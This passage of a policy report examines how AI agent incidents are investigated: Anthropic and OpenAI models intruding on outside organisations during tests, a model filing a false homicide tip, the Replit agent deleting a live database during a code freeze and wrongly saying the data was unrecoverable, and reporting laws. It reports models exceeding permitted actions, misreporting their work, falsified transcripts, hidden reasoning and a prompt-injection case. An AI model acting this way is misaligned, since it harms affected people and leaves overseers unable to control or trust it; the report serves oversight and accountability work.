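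These results undermine the July account because they suggest that the model's stated belief in a simulation had little effect on its actions. They are weaker evidence that the belief was insincere. Anthropic relied on AI graders whose work it could not fully check, and its readings of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence of a gap between what the model wrote and what it represented internally.

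Nobody outside Anthropic could have run such tests in July. They required the transcript, the same version of the model with its safeguards off and, for the internal readings, white-box access. The public had only Anthropic's summary and a promise to release one transcript. A careful reader could still see that the company was relying on the model's own explanations of its motives. Representative Greg Casar asked in August for evidence beyond the transcripts, but he could not produce it himself.

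The miscount was even harder to catch because the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so there were no complaints to check against the company's list. METR might also have missed the fourth case if Anthropic had handed over only what its first search found. But the prospect of an outside review helped, because Anthropic discovered the gap while preparing for it.

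The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own tests of Mythos 5. On 4 August it reported that the model had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection could not explain the behaviour. On 23 October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report from the institute.

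### Irregular and the unanswered letter

Irregular built the environments for all four intrusions. Although it was neither the developer nor a deployer, it may have held evidence that they would not have, such as records of network traffic leaving the test machines. Anthropic wrote that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs. Anthropic then conducted the July review with Irregular. This was practical, but it meant that the first account of the incidents came from the two organisations with most to explain. Irregular also began its own investigation. It said publicly that such risks required "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem", as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

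In a letter of 2 September, released by his office, Rep. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the contractor, Irregular, had seen unusual activity before 23 July, whether anybody had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. He had put similar questions to Anthropic on 10 August and considered its reply of 24 August insufficient. The company had not released the logs. It had not told him how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, or whether it had informed anyone when they did.

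He also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three intrusions were the only ones. A week later, the company disclosed the fourth. Anthropic found the missed transcripts sometime in August, so it may or may not have known about them when it replied.

The September post met one of Casar's requests by describing the experiments in detail, and Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run with it. Casar had set a deadline of 15 September, but he had no power to enforce it for his other requests. An NTSB investigator with the same questions could have subpoenaed both companies.

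### Forms on live websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had submitted forms they should not have, run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and gave fewer details than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the cases much less severe than the intrusions.

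The 20 incomplete visa applications belong to this group. A model filed one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Most therefore came after Anthropic had disclosed the first three intrusions and stopped its cybersecurity tests. The July review could not have prevented them, because it covered only cybersecurity tests, and the applications came from a different kind of exercise.

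The false tip to Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the message as spam and that it never reached homicide detectives. IANS' *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

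### How long the affected parties waited

In a similar case in June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

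| Incident in 2026 | Occurred | Developer detected it | Affected party notified | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: first three intrusions | From April | 24 July | From 27 July; all by 9 September | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
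| OpenAI: Services Australia (local dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |

Anthropic's delays were mainly in noticing incidents. It took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to tell the police, who called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The fourth intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. OpenAI found the Australian breach within eight weeks, through a retrospective review of billions of runs, but took another four weeks to tell the agency.

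OpenAI emailed the notice to an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public, and staff first saw it nearly 36 hours later during a daily check. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, he said that government officials had not heard of it until almost three months after it happened, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

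The Australian breach was outside the scope of the Hugging Face inquiry because it took place about a week before the period that OpenAI had agreed to let METR's team examine. OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, when the team was between its second and third visits.

An investigator who relied on complaints from victims would have opened few, if any, of these cases. The Philadelphia police and Services Australia both learned from the developer what had happened.

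### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in the September post. The agreement covers all four intrusions and is broader than the one OpenAI signed in July. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

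Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, and an extension may well be the reason. Anthropic's September account is more credible than the July one because it is less flattering and describes its methods, but no outsider has confirmed it yet.

### Evaluators who stay

METR's review starts from particular incidents. In October Anthropic also gave six METR staff standing access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

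In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Evaluators already inside a lab when something goes wrong have an advantage over a team that arrives three weeks later. They can learn which logs exist, so the company would be less likely to hand over an incomplete set by accident. They might also hear of a warning like the one OpenAI's staff failed to pass on in May. At OpenAI, whether they could pursue it would depend on the agreed scope, and the Hugging Face inquiry showed how much a scope can leave out.

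Anthropic compared its evaluators to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their daily work better than their legal position. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and banks have to let them in. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are there by agreement and may want to be invited back. Redaction is less worrying if the company uses it narrowly, since a public investigator would also have to protect trade secrets and working attack code, though it would decide for itself what to withhold.

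The arrangement also depends heavily on METR, a nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face attack, is reviewing Anthropic's four intrusions, has six people stationed at Anthropic and is one of the four assessors at OpenAI. If METR ran short of staff or had a dispute with a developer, few other organisations would have the experience to take over its work.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access to documents does little good if employees are afraid to explain them. By 2 October it was public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who might have shared material with an outside safety organisation (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026)).

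OpenAI gave its reasons for the dismissals a week later. It said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had done.

The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, the organisation OpenAI itself had brought in, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three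 for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in, which it did about five weeks later, at least formally.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine safety concern. The effect on other employees matters more to an investigator. METR's team had interviewed OpenAI researchers, and anyone who now gets a similar request has to guess which answers are safe to give, so it is easiest to say less. The three feared that people had already begun to do so.

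A company can reduce that risk by stating in advance what its staff may tell an evaluator. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, permits employees to share confidential information. These employees still rely on their employer's permission, whereas a witness subpoenaed by the NTSB does not need it.

### What they can see of a deployer's failure

Almost everything the developers disclosed in these months happened in their own training, testing or internal use. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, but the sources it listed were internal, such as evaluations and training environments, so the search would probably not have revealed a model misbehaving in a customer's product.

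If several customers complained of the same odd behaviour, an evaluator stationed at the developer might see the pattern before any of them did. With the right version of the model, the evaluator could also test whether the fault came from training. But the evaluator could see a customer's prompts and outputs only while the developer still held them, and the developer might have promised the customer not to show them to anyone else.

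The deployer's side of the record would still be missing, because neither company's embedded evaluators have a right to enter a customer's offices, read its documents or question its engineers. In the case of the financial advisory firm, METR's staff at the developer could run the model thousands of times and never see the corrupted document in the firm's store.

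## A failure in a deployed product: evidence split between firms

The financial advisory firm is hypothetical, but a similar failure happened in July 2025 at Replit, a company whose AI agent builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language. The agent deleted a customer's production database, which holds the data a live app depends on. Replit was the deployer, Anthropic had developed the model behind the agent, and other companies probably hosted the model and the database.

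### What happened to the database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. On 18 July, about nine days into building an app with Replit's agent, he announced online that the agent had deleted his database, which contained records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything. A file of standing instructions also required it to show him every proposed change and get his permission, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*.

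When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run "npm run db:push" without permission because "I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". Such commands usually change a database's structure to match the app's code, which can delete data. The agent also told him the data could not be recovered. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reported that he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and it worked. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, nevertheless refers to "permanent data loss".

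The harm was small, since Lemkin recovered the records and the app was, by his account, a demo. The case is still useful because he and Replit both discussed it in public, which few companies do after such a failure.

### Whose model it was, and what each party said

The Stack reported that Lemkin's agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to heise, Replit had apparently moved him from Opus to Sonnet because of cost and performance. Neither account establishes which model issued the command.

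Replit may have used Claude through Google's cloud service rather than directly from Anthropic. An undated Anthropic customer story, *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI*, describes this arrangement. If it was in place in July 2025, Google's servers handled the prompts, and Anthropic may never have had a copy. The database firm Neon may also hold evidence. Its *Replit App History* describes how Neon's technology lets Replit's customers return to earlier versions of their code and data.

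SaaStr, Lemkin's company, wrote in a blog post that the biggest problem was Replit's use of a single database for both testing and live data, which meant that an agent experimenting with the app could destroy real records. SaaStr admitted that it had never imagined Replit worked this way. It also complained that nothing enforced the freeze, that the agent had made false statements and could not consult Replit's own documentation, and that customers could not plan changes with the agent without letting it make them.

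Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said Replit had backups and had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically. A spokesperson told The Cyber Express that customers previously had to set up this separation themselves (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025). Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV. Replit explained its repairs publicly but does not appear to have published the postmortem.

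Fortune (2025), heise, The Stack and The Register quoted Lemkin or his posts, but none carried a comment from Anthropic, which made the model.

Lemkin published screenshots, but The Stack noted that he did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Even his instructions are uncertain. SaaStr wrote that he had given eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but The Register quoted him mentioning eleven such warnings just after describing a different failure, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The complete conversation would quickly show what the warnings were about.

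### Testing the possible causes

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how companies built the agent, including its training, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools the agent could use and the information it received. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, how it interpreted that, what it decided and how it acted. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

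The groups form a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to harm. A single incident can have causes in all three. The table applies the framework to the Replit incident. Its hypotheses and likely holders of evidence are inferences from the public accounts, since no outside body has investigated.

| Possible cause | Group | Record that would test it | Likely holder |
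|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's software could not block changes during a freeze | System | Scaffolding code, its change history and logs of its checks | Replit |
| The freeze or the standing instructions dropped out of a long conversation | System | The exact text sent to the model | Replit; perhaps Google |
| Replit had switched to a model that follows instructions less reliably | System | The model version behind each reply | Replit and Google |
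| Training made the model too ready to act without asking | System | Training data and feedback; repeated tests of the same version | Anthropic |
| The agent had access to live data it did not need | Contextual | Database settings and the agent's permissions | Replit |
| Lemkin's instructions conflicted with each other | Contextual | The full conversation | Lemkin and Replit |
| Something else had already emptied the database | Contextual | Database logs and earlier snapshots | Replit; perhaps Neon |
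| The agent misread the result of a query | Cognitive | The query, its result and the model's reasoning | Replit; perhaps Google |
| The agent recognised the freeze and ran the command anyway | Cognitive | The model's reasoning and tool calls | Replit; perhaps Google |

The possibility that something else had emptied the database deserved more attention. The agent wrote that it ran the command because the database already looked empty. If so, an earlier action by the agent or a fault in the database, rather than the command, may have deleted the records. The query could also have failed and returned nothing while the data was still there. Investigators would need more than the agent's apology to tell which of these happened, such as a database log with timestamps.

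The word "panicked" is poor evidence too. The model gave this explanation afterwards, in answer to an angry customer, and SaaStr then repeated it in its account of the cause. Reasoning recorded before the command would be better evidence, but still imperfect. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised models for writing about plans to cheat, and the models learned to hide those plans.

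The shared database is the best-supported cause, because SaaStr and Replit agree on it. Separating the databases should prevent this particular accident whatever the model was doing, but it would not explain why the model ignored the freeze, and it would protect only Replit's customers. In April 2026 an agent from another coding company, Cursor, was running Claude Opus 4.6 when it deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database entry, the deletion also removed the backups because of how the hosting company, Railway, handled the request.

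Two cases involving Claude don't show that Claude is unusually dangerous, since many coding tools use it. In both cases the agent also had access to live data. To find out whether the models share a weakness, an investigator would need records from both deployers and tests of both versions, and neither deployer could do that alone.

### What each investigator could conclude

Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow their fictional advisory firm to the end of its investigation and assign a confidence level to each of three investigators' findings.

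| Investigator | What it can show | What it cannot establish | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The assistant's behaviour traces back to tampered examples used in later training | Whether the firm's own controls worked, without the firm's records | High |
| Deployer | A suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour alone, and the payment checks ran as configured | Whether the fault lies in the model's training | Medium |
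| Regulator | The harmful behaviour is systematic, judging by tests on a substitute model | Whether it came from the model or from what the firm fed into it | Low |

By the time the regulator starts investigating, the developer has updated the model. The regulator has only transcripts and the version names that the companies reported. The final account in the example grades each claim separately instead of giving one verdict. This is a sensible way to combine evidence from firms with different access.

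The comparison is an illustration, not an experiment, and its result depends on where the fault lies. Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose tampered training data as the cause, so the developer held the decisive evidence. At Replit, the best-supported cause was the deployer's database set-up, which Anthropic could not have found by examining the model's weights. High confidence also assumes that the developer reports its findings honestly. An outside investigator would want to repeat the developer's analysis, particularly since the methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are approximate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating their results as indications, not proof.

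They add that the model may have worked as its developer intended, with no attack or tampering, and still produced a harmful result. Investigators looking for a culprit could miss this possibility.

They advise first collecting the evidence that will disappear soonest, such as the contents of the chips' memory and the full text given to the model. Server logs last longer. A firm's document store survives but keeps changing, while weights and training data are the most stable. This order works against the people harmed, because they can seldom capture the short-lived evidence and the developer usually holds the lasting evidence.

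At Replit, the repair may have removed some of the evidence. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that checkpoints save the project's files, the AI conversation and any connected databases. The Stack quoted documentation stating that a rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including database changes and the conversation. Lemkin understandably wanted his data back, but unless Replit kept a separate copy, restoring the app could have removed the state of the database just after the failure and the conversation that led to it. An airline has to preserve wreckage, but no equivalent rule required Lemkin or Replit to copy the damaged project before restoring it.

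### When logs are enough, and when investigators need the model

Complete logs would be enough to answer many questions. They could show which command ran, which model issued it, whether the freeze was still in the prompt and what the database contained beforehand. An investigator who found that the freeze had dropped out of the prompt could recommend fixing the scaffolding without seeing the model's weights.

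An investigator cannot tell from logs how likely the failure was. To measure that, somebody has to run the same version of the model many times from the same starting point, with the same conversation, files, tool responses and settings. The investigator can then change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the freeze or the result of the database query, and see whether the agent behaves differently.

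An investigator doesn't always need the weights to run these tests. If the developer still offers the exact version to customers and permits the tests, the investigator can send it prompts over the internet. If the developer has withdrawn that version or changed how it runs, the investigator needs the developer's help. Answering questions about training or the model's internal activity requires white-box access.

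One rerun proves very little, because most models' outputs are partly random. Suppose that in Lemkin's situation the model would run the destructive command 2% of the time. An investigator who reran the situation once would have a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong, so the test would hardly distinguish this model from one that never runs the command. The chance of seeing at least one deletion in *n* reruns is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% for 10 reruns and 64% for 50. Reaching 95% takes 149 reruns.

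If a single rerun did delete the database, it would show that the model can behave this way, but the rate could still be 2% or 50%, a difference that matters a great deal to a company with thousands of customers. Testing a fix takes even more runs. If a clearer instruction cut the rate from 2% to 1%, an investigator would need about 2,300 runs with each version of the instruction to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

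### Why the records may be missing or closed

The logs an investigator needs can contain passwords, medical details or a customer's unreleased product, so companies have good reasons to delete them quickly. Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer may have nothing to hand over even if it wants to cooperate. Ezell and colleagues suggest that granting such agreements only to approved customers could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. Nobody was misusing the agent at Replit, so this restriction would not have helped there.

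Redaction helps protect privacy but can remove the text that caused an incident. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. To learn why the model followed the instructions, an investigator would need the text of the email and the model's reasoning. In a real attack, the email would be in somebody's private inbox.

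Trade secrets give the firms reason to withhold evidence from each other as well as from outsiders. Replit's scaffolding is a large part of what it sells, and Anthropic has its own coding agent, so Replit might not want to show the scaffolding to its supplier. Anthropic would have similar reasons to keep its training methods from a customer that also buys from its rivals. A public investigator could examine both in confidence, whereas a joint inquiry by the two companies would probably omit some of the evidence.

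Developers also withdraw old models. The weights are the most important part to keep, but running the model as before may also require the old software, settings and safety filters. If the developer has kept only the weights, a rerun could differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the incident.

Open-weight models reverse the problem, since anyone can test them but only the deployer has the logs. If Replit had run one on its own servers, an investigator could have confirmed that they had the same model by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. If Replit had trained the model further, the investigator would have needed to test Replit's version instead of the public one. Because copies would be running on many companies' machines, nobody would have a central record of similar failures.

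### The New York Times order

Courts can stop a company from deleting logs, but their orders can be too broad. In the best-known example, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 after finding that one of OpenAI's models could reproduce many of its articles. In May 2025, federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete.

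The Times and other publishers wanted the logs as possible evidence of copyright infringement. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy commitments to millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new chats ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. The parties then disputed who could read the material. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

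The publishers had a real concern, because OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order came more than 16 months after the suit began and could not recover chats that were already gone. It also left out business customers with zero-retention agreements, so it would not have preserved the developer's records of many deployers' incidents. An accident investigator could usually ask for much less than the Times did, because the investigator would know which session had failed. A hold on Lemkin's project alone would have affected few other people.

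### Character.AI's records in bankruptcy

Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters. The company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). It developed both the product and its own models, so an investigator would have had one company to approach. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy and put the stored chats up for sale.

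Character.AI's proposed sale covered private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. It also included the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. The company's models and training datasets were also available for sale or licence, as Jones (2026) noted in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Together these would amount to nearly everything an investigator could ask for. The company has faced allegations that its chatbots encouraged sexual conversations and talk of self-harm with minors. The chats could help test those allegations, and the risk scores could help show which users the company knew to be in danger.

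Forty-two attorneys general opposed the terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which summarises a press release from California's attorney general. They objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour deletion requests, and could pass the data on without telling the court. They also said the company had given bidders information about its safety failures that it had not shared with the states, the court or its users. These are one side's claims, but if the last one is right, bidders learned more about the failures than the public officials responsible for consumer protection.

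In early December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the winning bid was more than $32 million. The sale still needed the court's approval. The buyer would receive user data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

Keeping minors' chats out of the sale protects their privacy, and the attorneys general had asked for at least that. But it leaves open who will look after the chats if the old company winds down. Deleting them would protect the children from further exposure but destroy evidence of what the chatbots told them. A court could instead order a custodian to keep a sealed copy for a fixed period, open only to families and authorised investigators. A bankrupt company's creditors would probably object to paying for this.

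Records also become less useful when the people who understand them leave. The opening bidder's proposed contract required it to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer. An investigator who arrived a year later might find the chats intact but no engineer left to explain how the company had calculated its risk scores.

### What would keep the evidence usable

The simplest remedy would be a duty to preserve evidence that starts with the incident and covers every company in the chain. For Replit, this would have meant copying the damaged project before restoring it and telling the companies that hosted the model and database to keep their records. The notice would have to go out quickly, since logs kept for 30 days may be deleted before an investigator works out which companies were involved. Storing one project costs little, but the copy may contain personal data that someone could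 steal, so the duty should have an end date.

A duty to preserve logs after an incident doesn't help if nobody notices the failure before the logs are deleted. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest keeping logs longer from the start when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or helping people with financial decisions. This seems a reasonable compromise, although the records kept longest would be the most sensitive ones, and so the most harmful if leaked. They also recommend attaching timestamps and anonymised session identifiers to the logs. If Replit and Google used the same identifier for a request, an investigator could match their records without searching through other customers' conversations.

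Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record of the model version, settings and retrieved documents behind each output. Such a record would have shown whether Opus or Sonnet issued the command. Companies might resist attestation because it would reveal when they switch customers to a cheaper model.

Investigators can examine weights and training records at the developer's offices, as METR's team examined transcripts at OpenAI. On-site access keeps trade secrets on the premises and lets investigators question the engineers. But it takes up the engineers' time, and investigators have to use the company's machines and often its tools. A small board could do this for a few major cases a year but not for hundreds.

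A secure interface would suit repeated testing better. The developer would keep the weights and let an investigator run the exact version remotely, with access to its internal activity if the case required it. Building an interface that attackers could not use to steal the model would be expensive. The developer could also see every test and work out what the investigator suspected, unless rules restricted who could read the interface's logs.

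The computing costs depend on how much of the incident investigators have to repeat. Lemkin paid $607.70 in extra charges for three and a half days of work with the agent, according to The Register. Repeating all of that work 149 times at the same prices would cost about $90,000. If somebody had kept a checkpoint from just before the command, starting each run there would probably cost a small fraction of that.

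## What reporting laws tell an investigator: California, New York, Washington and the European Union

An investigator can ask for logs only after hearing that something has gone wrong. NHTSA learns of most problems with automated cars through its reporting order. For general-purpose models, California has required reports since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. The US government asks developers of these models for reports but cannot require them to report. The European Union already requires reports for the most powerful models but has postponed its rules for high-risk products.

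### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
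- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

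The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The attack on Hugging Face tested SB 53 in its first year. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident the law covers, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

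The deception clause is more debatable. SB 53 excludes only deception during a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it states that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The falsified transcripts that METR's team found might count as deception, though lawyers could argue over whether they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The team found them only after Snow had spoken, and SB 53 gave his office no power to demand the transcripts.

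Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that revive the shutdown requirement (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In November his office announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California may therefore soon require more than SB 53 does.

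### What the state offices receive

A California developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form has to cover only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. An investigator could open a case with this information but would need more to identify a cause.

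California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports. It can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 does not let it question staff, demand logs or test a model. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has wider powers under other laws, and he announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack even though OpenAI had no duty to report it.

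Only large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million) can be fined for failing to report. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above that threshold. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the act.

New York's deadline is much shorter. A developer has 72 hours from the point at which it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York law also contains three provisions that an investigator would find useful:

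- Each large developer must name three contacts, one of whom is responsible for answering government inquiries.
- Large developers pay the office's running costs, so it depends less on the state budget.
- The office can write rules that require more information after an incident.

If the office used that last power to ask for logs and model versions, New York could get much better evidence than California gets, without a new law.

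Neither deadline helps when a company is slow to notice an incident. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip was too minor for either state law, and New York's 72-hour rule would not have shortened that delay even if it had applied.

Both states keep the reports confidential and publish anonymised totals once a year, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The totals may not settle this, because if California reports zero incidents, readers will not know whether nothing serious happened or companies failed to report it.

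Employees can sometimes supply the missing information. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR. A researcher in the same position as the three OpenAI dismissed would therefore have clearer protection under SB 53 for reporting to the attorney general than for talking to an evaluator the company had invited in. The RAISE Act has no comparable section.

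### Europe's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and products. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a developer's model, which could include an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

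The other duties concern high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education or emergency care, or as safety components of regulated products. The Act calls the company that puts such a system on the market the "provider", even if another company developed the model inside it, and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer".

Article 26 requires a deployer to keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product safety rules. Article 73 requires the provider to report to that authority within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within ten if someone has died, or within two if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. The definition of a serious incident also covers serious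 harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and it has no 50-casualty threshold.

The provider then investigates its own product, so the first account of the incident comes from a company that may be at fault, as happened with Cruise. Before informing the authority, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is the closest any of these laws comes to the duty to preserve an aircraft's wreckage.

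These product rules were due to apply from August 2026. In June the EU postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

| | California | New York | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most powerful models |
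|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who reports | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Provider; the deployer must also alert the authority | Developer |
| What counts | Four critical safety incidents | The same four | Serious incidents, including a single death | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
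| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | National authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Individual reports published | No | No | No | No |
| What the recipient can demand | Nothing more | Nothing more yet, but it can add requirements by rule | Documents, logs, training data and, if other checks are not enough, source code | Documents, and access to the model to evaluate it |

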